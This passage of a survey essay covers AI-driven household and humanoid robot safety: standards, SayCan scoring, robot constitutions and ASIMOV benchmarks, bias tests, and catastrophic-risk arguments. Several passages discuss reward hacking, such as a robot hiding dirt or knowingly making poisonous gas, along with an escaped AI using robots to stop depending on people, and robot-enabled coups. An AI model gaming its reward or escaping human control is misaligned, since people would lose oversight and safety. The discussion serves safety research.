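| Self-learning system exceeding its remit | Robot learns to lock the kitchen door | Limit what it can learn to do | Test it in many kitchens |

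The first three checks are imperfect but feasible. A company can interview 50 children and change the robot's face if too many feel sorry for it. Such checks let engineers act on worries that Veruggio could only list in 2004.

The fourth hazard comes closest to the alignment researchers' concern, and it appeared in the standard two months before *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. The check for it is also the least convincing, because a robot might behave well in every test kitchen and then find a new way to raise its score in the next one, or exceed its remit in a way nobody thought to test. The standard included the problem in an ordinary risk assessment, but designers still had no reliable way to estimate how likely it was.

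BS 8611 is a guide, so manufacturers can ignore it, and it says little about machines more capable than people. Even so, it was useful to both fields it drew on, because it covered hazards that the safety engineers' basic standard left out and gave roboethicists a procedure that a company could follow before selling a robot. The British Standards Institution issued a revised edition in 2023.

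## Household and humanoid robots run by language models

The alignment papers of 2016 described imaginary robots that cleaned or fetched coffee. Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025) point out in *Embodied AI* that many of the best-known papers on safe AI design used such robots as examples. Several companies are now building real ones that take spoken requests and use a general AI model to decide what to do.

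A safety engineer cannot list the hazards of a robot run by a language model as completely as those of a Roomba, because the owner can ask the robot to do anything its arms are capable of, including jobs that nobody considered in the risk assessment.

### From a spoken request to a movement

*Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robots that learn, gives the example of a robot that has to find a cup, wash it and put it in a particular place. A model combines the request with camera images and chooses the next action, such as grasping the cup. A controller turns that action into motor commands and corrects them as the arm moves. The model then chooses again, using new information from the sensors. Some robots use separate programs for these steps, while others use a vision-language-action model, a single network that turns images and words into movements.

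If the gripper closes without holding the cup, the robot may have used an outdated position, chosen a bad grip or moved too late. Even if every movement succeeds, the cup may still be dirty, so the robot needs a separate sign that the cup is clean. Designers of the imaginary office cleaner had the same problem when deciding what to reward.

SayCan, an influential method for choosing a robot's actions, multiplies two probabilities. A language model estimates how well each action fits the request, and another part of the system estimates how likely the robot is to succeed at that action.

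Suppose a parent asks a robot to clean the bath with the two bottles beside it. One contains chlorine bleach and the other an acidic limescale remover, which release toxic chlorine gas when mixed. A toddler is playing on the bathroom floor. The robot might score its options like this:

- Pouring both products into a bucket: 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54
- Using only one product: 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27
- Asking the parent what to do: 0.1 × 1.0 = 0.10

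The robot mixes the products because that option has the highest score. Neither probability measures harm. A language model trained on some chemistry may give mixing a low probability, but the formula does not require this.

Designers can protect the child at several points. A learned refusal acts when the model chooses what to do, so it can depend on whether the bottles contain bleach or water. A physical limit acts on the motors whatever the model chose, but a limit on force is the same for both liquids. A person can approve the plan beforehand or take control while the robot is moving. Gao and colleagues treat human takeover as one of four kinds of safety mechanism, along with constraints, monitoring and recovery.

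Some companies already have people control their robots, partly to make up for what the robots cannot do. Deccan Herald reports that 1X Technologies offered NEO, a $20,000 home robot, for delivery in 2026, and that employees would control it remotely for some tasks while it learned them. An operator might read the labels on the bottles but could not smell the gas, and would also be looking into a family's bathroom. Remote operators cost money, so a company has a reason to use fewer of them as the robot improves, but Gao and colleagues warn that withholding necessary help can make a robot less safe.

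### Robot constitutions

In 2009 some roboticists said they could not build Asimov's laws into a robot because the laws were in English. Engineers can now put English rules into the instructions they give a model. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, call such a set of rules a constitution. The researchers, all at Google DeepMind, wanted to know whether a constitution would improve semantic safety, a robot's ability to recognise dangers that depend on what things are and mean. For example, a robot should not put a soft toy on a hot stove or serve peanuts to someone with a nut allergy.

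Nobody can safely collect thousands of real examples of robots doing such things. Sermanet and colleagues instead built a set of test questions, called ASIMOV, from two main sources:

1. They took ordinary pictures of homes and offices, many of them from robots' own cameras. The model Gemini 1.5 Pro suggested a dangerous addition, such as a chainsaw on a table, and an image generator added it. Gemini then wrote situations and instructions to go with the new picture.
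2. They took 338,265 reports of injuries from American hospital emergency departments in 2023. Gemini turned them into situations told by the injured person or somebody nearby, with actions that would make the injury more or less likely.

People then judged 1,140 of the instructions in the test set. The same instruction could be acceptable in one situation and not in another. Picking up a chainsaw, for example, might be right for a demolition robot but wrong for a robot clearing a dinner table.

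Gemini also wrote rules that would have prevented each danger, such as never pointing a running chainsaw at a living being. The researchers combined these rules into constitutions and had Gemini look for situations in which a rule gave a bad result. Asimov's first law, for instance, might stop a robot surgeon from saving a patient because surgery injures people. Gemini's amendment allowed harm that prevents greater harm. This exception is sensible in an operating theatre, but Muehlhauser and Helm thought a superintelligence might pursue the goal of minimising harm disastrously.

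#### What the rules changed

The researchers tested 339 constitutions and measured how often the model's judgements matched people's. They also tested a version of the model that reversed its own judgements of good and bad, to see how much protection the rules gave when its judgement was unreliable.

| Rules given to Gemini 1.5 Pro | Length in characters | Matches people's judgement | Matches with reversed judgement |
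|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83.6% | 33.6% |
| Asimov's three laws | 370 | 85.1% | 65.1% |
| Two lines about a good person | 929 | 88.8% | 61.3% |
| 128 rules based on science fiction | 17,413 | 83.9% | 79.6% |
| 128 rules based on images, amended ten times | 297,982 | 87.7% | 80.9% |

In ordinary use, the longest constitution in the table, which is as long as a short novel, reduced mistakes by about a quarter, from 16.4% to 12.3%. A two-line constitution worked slightly better. Long, specific rules helped much more when the model's judgement was bad, because a rule such as "do not leave the fenced area" needs little moral interpretation.

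Part of the gain may come from a less ambiguous question. When the model had a constitution, the researchers asked whether an instruction broke the rules, rather than whether it was undesirable, as they did without one.

On the injury questions, Gemini's score rose from 89.7% without rules to 94.7% with the best constitution. People had judged only 163 of those instructions, so the gap is about eight answers. Asimov's laws slightly lowered Gemini's score but raised that of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo.

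In a live test over a video call, the model correctly allowed a person to cut a banana and objected to cutting a hand. In another test, it refused to let someone cut a banana because a rule protected fragile objects. It also objected to cutting an egg because it counted the egg as a living thing. Such mistakes would annoy an owner, who might then switch the rules off.

The ASIMOV questions include a version of Bostrom's paperclip scenario, in which the model has to choose between making paperclips with reasonable resources and taking over the world economy to make more. Sermanet and colleagues argue that common sense would prevent a model from turning every atom into paperclips, much as Brooks had argued in 2017. As with Brooks's argument, understanding is not enough to ensure safe behavior, so a correct answer is weak evidence of what the same model would do if training had rewarded it for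 making paperclips.

#### A second model as a guard

Sermanet and colleagues warn that their constitutions are not for robots that need safety guarantees. They propose putting the rules in a physically separate "safety brain" that checks each instruction before it reaches the robot's body. They did not build this system, but they tested a second model as a checker on seven dangerous driving commands. The model caught five without a constitution or special prompting, and all seven with one of the generated constitutions. It also caught all seven with special prompting alone, so the experiment does not show that the rules were necessary.

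The proposal resembles the separate circuits that safety engineers use, but its two checks are less independent. If two independent checks each miss 10% of dangers, together they miss only 1%. Two language models trained on similar text may make the same mistakes, in which case the second adds little. A gas sensor wired directly to an alarm would be a more independent check on the cleaning robot, because it does not depend on either model's knowledge of chemistry.

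### The second ASIMOV benchmark

Later in 2025, much of the same group published a harder version. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 319 written situations, 287 generated videos and 164 images with a physical limit to obey. In one written situation, taken from a real hospital report, a three-year-old has put one of a grandmother's pills in his mouth. The model has to identify the likely injury and its severity, then judge whether telling the grandmother would reduce the danger.

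GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 identified the type of injury in 92.3% of the written situations on average. The top models were right about an action's effect only 74% of the time, and about the severity of any injury that might still follow 66% of the time. GPT-5's accuracy fell by 40% on video, Claude's by 27%, and Gemini's by less.

For the videos, the models also had to identify the last moment at which a robot could have prevented the injury. Gemini was off by 0.75 seconds on average. A person walking at 1.6 m/s covers 1.2 metres in that time, so a robot that reacted that late could easily miss its chance to help.

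The images tested whether a model could apply a robot's limits to what they showed. One robot could lift up to 10 kg with one arm and up to 20 kg with both, and the model had to point to the objects the robot could safely handle. The best general model broke the stated limits in more than 30% of cases. After training on 200 extra examples, one of Google's robot models broke fewer limits than any of the others.

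Jindal and colleagues drew on ISO 10218 and ISO/TS 15066 for these limits, which connects the benchmark to safety engineering. They hope such AI systems will eventually meet the standards that define performance levels, but the gap is large. A robot that has to recognise one serious danger a day and gets 92.3% of them right will miss one about every 13 days. Performance level d (PL d), the usual level for industrial robots, means less than one dangerous failure in about 114 years. To match it, the robot would have to be right about 99.998% of the time.

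This comparison is rough, because the benchmark concentrates on unusual dangers and a wrong answer would not necessarily injure anyone. Newer models probably do better than those of September 2025. But even if the score rose from 92% to 99%, a robot would be far less reliable than engineers expect a gate switch to be. For now, engineers have good reason to keep hard limits wherever they can. For example, a sensor in a robot's arm can stop it from lifting 20 kg without the robot having to understand what the object is.

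### Tests of prejudice and harmful requests

Roboethicists had worried about people misusing robots and about which people robots might treat badly. In *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, Azeem, Hundt and colleagues (2024) tested language models for such problems, without using physical robots.

First, they used SayCan's method to measure how descriptions of people changed a model's choices. They asked, for example, whether an office cleaning robot should expect a person's room to be clean, acceptable or dirty, and repeated the question with different nationalities, religions, disabilities and ages. When a robot had to choose between two people, they reversed the order of the names and averaged the results, in case the model favoured the first name listed.

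GPT-3.5 predicted a dirty room for a "Gypsy" person but not for a "Romani" person, although both words refer to the same group. It assigned low trust to blind and paralysed people as partners in factory work. For help with cooking dinner, it almost always chose a non-disabled person over a disabled one, whatever the disability. However, it gave white and able-bodied people low priority for rescue, so not every difference favoured dominant groups.

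A designer could avoid some of these results by not telling the model about a person's religion or disability. But a robot with cameras and microphones will often pick up this information anyway, and some tasks require it, such as helping a blind person safely.

The second experiment covered 31 harmful tasks, including theft, blackmail and removing people's mobility aids. The researchers told four chatbots that they controlled a robot with arms, then asked whether each task was acceptable and feasible. Some tasks, such as identifying criminals by their appearance, were impossible to do properly.

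| Chatbot, December 2023 | Harmful tasks called acceptable | Harmful tasks called feasible | Impossible tasks called feasible |
|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingChat (Llama 2) | 10 | 13 | 4 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 8 | 17 | 6 |
| Gemini | 3 | 7 | 2 |
| Copilot (GPT-4) | 1 | 4 | 2 |

Taking away a mobility aid without its user's permission was the only harmful task that all four models accepted, and the only one Copilot accepted. It could leave a wheelchair user unable to move, though the request sounds like tidying up. A force limit would not prevent this, because the robot could push the wheelchair into a corner gently.

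Azeem and colleagues count a model as unsafe if it fails even once. They compare this with aviation, where engineers who find a critical fault in an early test assume the aircraft is unsafe until they fix it. The rule is reasonable for deciding whether to release a general-purpose robot. It is less useful for comparing models, since Copilot, with one unacceptable answer, and HuggingChat, with ten, both fail.

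The second column is also hard to interpret. Blackmail is feasible, so a model that rates it feasible may be right, as long as it also refuses to do it. The researchers also ran each set of questions only once per model, on chatbots that are now three years old. Their finding that models made fewer mistakes when asked about acceptability as well as difficulty is probably more durable. Like the work on constitutions, it suggests that designers should make a model consider harm explicitly.

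### One scheme for standards, contact and alignment

By autumn 2026, surveys were classifying these concerns within common schemes. In *From bits to atoms*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish three kinds of safety. Functional safety deals with component failures, physical safety with harmful contact, and behavioural safety with bad decisions by systems whose parts all work. They assign ISO 10218 to functional safety, ISO/TS 15066 and the care-robot standard ISO 13482 to physical safety, and value alignment to behavioural safety. Their examples of behavioural risk include specification gaming, another name for much of what Amodei and colleagues called reward hacking.

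Feng and colleagues argue that a robot needs all three kinds of safety at once. They are right, and many earlier writers in the three fields did not acknowledge as much. They also trace how a fault in one part of a robot can affect others. For example, a false sensor reading can make the model detect an obstacle that isn't there, causing the robot to brake suddenly.

The connection is weaker for alignment. Feng and colleagues propose measuring alignment by how often a robot completes its task according to a reward model, a program that scores behaviour. A cleaning robot that hides dirt under a rug can complete its task according to a bad reward model, so the measure would give a high score to the failure it should detect. Control is easier to measure in their scheme, for instance by how quickly a safety interlock responds.

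Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction*, connect a robot's decisions with physical limits more precisely. They define a safety margin

ρ = 1 − F / F_max

where F is the contact force and F_max is the largest force allowed for that person and situation. With the chest limit of 280 N used earlier for a factory robot, a contact of 140 N has a margin of 0.5. A contact of 447 N has a margin of about −0.6, which means it breaks the limit.

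The robot has to predict the force before it moves, and its predictions may be wrong. Pagliarani and colleagues want it to calculate a cautious lower bound on the margin for each action. If the designer allows a 5% error rate, the real margin should fall below the bound in no more than 5% of validation trials. The robot may take an action only if the bound is above zero, and otherwise has to do something safer. Suppose the bound for handing over a cup is 0.2 at low speed and −0.1 at high speed. The robot must choose the low speed, even if its owner wants it to hurry. The two parts of the scheme are connected because the robot's uncertainty directly limits what it may do.

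Their other two requirements are that people can anticipate the robot's movements and have accurate expectations of its abilities. They call the latter "perceptual alignment", which has little to do with what people worried about catastrophic risk mean by alignment. Sermanet and colleagues use the word to mean how often a model's answers match people's. A reader who finds "alignment" in all these papers could wrongly conclude that they had solved the same problem.

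In *A Hazard-Informed Data Pipeline for Robotics Physical Safety*, Odinokov and Yavorskiy (2026) try to turn a risk assessment into training data. Their example is a humanoid in a kindergarten that must put objects at least 10 cm from the edge of a table. They list who could be harmed and how, simulate thousands of tables and cans, and label each placement as safe or unsafe. A model trained on this data would override the robot's planner if the planner tried to put a can too close to the edge. The method lets a learning system use an engineer's hazard list, but Odinokov and Yavorskiy, who work for a robot safety company, report no test results. The 10 cm rule also ignores what an object contains, so a cup of bleach 11 cm from the edge would count as safe.

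### The cleaning products and the three traditions

The request to clean the bath shows how far the different methods overlap.

| Danger | Who is most likely to catch it | Possible protection |
|---|---|---|
| The arm hits the child | Safety engineer | Low force and speed, stop when the child is close |
| The robot drops an open bottle | Safety engineer | Gripper that holds without power, closed containers |
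| The products release chlorine | Researcher testing semantic safety | Refusal to mix them, gas sensor |
| A score for a clean bath ignores the air | Alignment researcher | Wider checks on results, penalty for unsafe methods |
| The parent leaves because the robot is there | Roboethicist | Honest advertising, clear limits on the robot's role |
| Remote staff see the child undressed | Roboethicist | No cameras in the bathroom, or local processing |

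An engineer could also catch the risk of the robot mixing cleaning products and releasing chlorine gas. ISO 12100 covers harm from substances, and an engineer who listed "cleans baths with household products" as an intended use would look up which products react with each other. The engineer might then allow the robot to handle only one approved product. That is probably the safest answer, but it gives up some of the flexibility people would buy the robot for.

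The contact margin does not detect this danger. If the robot never touches the child, F is 0 and ρ is 1, its highest possible value, even as the room fills with gas. Pagliarani and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and say that chemical, thermal and electrical hazards need other criteria.

Asking the parent may not help either. In the off-switch game, the robot benefits from asking because the person knows whether the action is good, but this parent suggested the mixture and may not know it is dangerous. A robot with better information about chemistry should refuse even if the parent insists. It can refuse without resisting control, since the parent can still switch it off and clean the bath by hand.

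Refusing or shutting down is not always enough either. If the robot has already poured the second product, an emergency stop will halt its arm but not the reaction. The robot should warn the parent to take the child outside and air out the house. Jindal and colleagues' questions about the effects of actions come closest to testing this ability, and the top models got about a quarter of them wrong.

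Alignment research matters most if the robot can identify the mixture as poisonous but makes it anyway. That could happen if training rewarded it for clean baths and nobody checked the air. Asking it more questions about household chemistry would not reveal the problem, because it would answer them correctly.

### Humanoids and the standards they lack

Many companies want to give these models humanlike bodies. One such company, Figure AI, has raised almost $2 billion since 2022 to develop humanoids for work ranging from manufacturing to elder care, according to Deccan Herald. Brooks told the newspaper that people judge what a robot can do by its appearance, and that they expect a humanoid to do everything a person can. Parents might trust one with a child just because it looks human.

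In his September 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Brooks advised people to stay at least 3 metres away from full-size walking robots. He expects no humanoid to be certified for use around people until someone invents a much safer way for it to walk on two legs. Briefly's *Why iRobot's founder won't go within 10 feet of today's walking robots* reports that he was once too close to Agility Robotics' Digit humanoid when it fell, and has not approached a walking one since.

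Brooks's advice to stay three metres away seems cautious but not excessive. An average humanoid is about 1.6 metres tall, so it could hit somebody 1.6 metres away by falling over, and somebody farther away if it stretched out an arm or stumbled first. In a small kitchen, following the advice would mean leaving the room. Companies may be able to reduce the danger with lighter bodies, and 1X says that new mechanisms make NEO uniquely safe around people. Softer designs have had drawbacks, though. Brooks's company Rethink Robotics made robots that were safe to work beside, but industry observers blamed its failure partly on safety mechanisms that made the robots less precise.

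Outsiders have little information about how carefully companies test their humanoids. Companies' videos do not help much, since they rarely show people near the robots. In November 2025 Figure's former head of product safety sued the company, claiming that it had fired him after he tried to introduce strict safety guidelines. Figure denied this and said it had fired him for poor performance.

#### What ISO is writing

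When ISO's members proposed a standard for balancing robots, they said existing standards were unsuitable. ISO 10218 covers industrial robots but not the dangers that arise when they move around. The standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes machines that must actively balance, and ISO 13482, for personal care robots, does not apply to industrial sites.

The new standard, ISO 25785-1, is meant to fill that gap. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* covers machines with any number of legs, wheels or arms, as long as they need active control to stay upright. A two-wheeled robot that looks nothing like a person could therefore fall under it. Novanta's *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built*, a robot supplier's account, says development began in July 2025 and should take three years, which would put publication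 around mid-2028.

The standard would not help much with the bathroom, because it applies to industrial environments. Its scope, as published by DIN, the German standards body, also excludes hazards from handling dangerous loads such as acids and bases. This is reasonable for a factory, where specialists can assess chemicals separately, but a family has no such specialist.

A humanoid in a home would more naturally fall under ISO 13482, which ISO published in 2014, long before language models could plan a robot's work. In *The Future of Humanoid Standards*, Prather argues that existing standards overlook balance, emotional influence and untrained users. All three would matter in a bathroom where a robot might fall on a child, the child might treat it as a friend, and the parent has no training in robot safety.

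ISO has also begun work on requirements common to industrial and service robots, which could bring some of the rigour of factory standards into homes. *Robotics — Safety requirements*, which was a working draft in January 2026, describes service robots as ones that people of any age or ability may use. The European Union's Machinery Regulation will apply to many service robots from January 2027, but it requires machines to be safe without specifying how to make a humanoid fall safely.

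### Whether bodies matter to catastrophic risk

Häggström argues that an AI system does not need a body to do great harm, because it can get people to act for it. If he is right, most of the danger would remain even if household robots were perfectly safe.

Perlo and colleagues accept that many of the risks from robots extend those from AI without a body, but they argue that bodies add new ones. Workers have some power because employers need them. If robots do more of the work, their owners will depend less on other people, who may in turn depend more on the owners for goods and services. Perlo and colleagues think this could concentrate economic and political power, and might eventually make a coup with robots possible.

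The argument also applies to an AI system that has escaped human control. Today such a system would need people to run power stations, repair computers and make new chips. Those people could refuse, and a system that planned ahead would have reason to keep them alive. Enough capable robots would end its dependence on people. Robots may therefore matter more to whether an AI system could survive without people after a catastrophe than to whether it could start one.

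Perlo and colleagues mention a coup only briefly and do not estimate how likely it is. They also concentrate on civilian robots, although an attempt to seize power would probably depend more on military ones. Their argument is still useful because people could observe each step, such as how many jobs robots can do and how few companies control them.

More than 50 million Roombas have worked in private homes, but nobody could take over a country with them, so large numbers alone are not enough. Brooks expects today's humanoids to be mostly forgotten within 15 years, replaced by wheeled robots with several arms and narrower jobs. He also told Deccan Herald that people would not create humanlike intelligence artificially for another 300 years. Given his good record on robot bodies, a robot workforce that could do without people may well be a long way off. But that workforce would not have to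 look human, and specialised machines could do much of the work.

Robots that share software pose a more ordinary danger well before that. Feng and colleagues include remote updates and models shared by whole fleets in their scheme. If a million robots run the same model and each mixes dangerous cleaning products once in 10,000 days, they will cause 100 such accidents a day. A company could fix all the robots with one update, but a bad update could also reach all of them at once.

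Safety standards address only part of the risk from household and humanoid robots. An engineer can test whether one robot falls safely, keeps its grip and stops when someone presses the stop button. A manufacturer can then sell a million robots that pass, because the tests do not limit how many robots one company or AI system may control.
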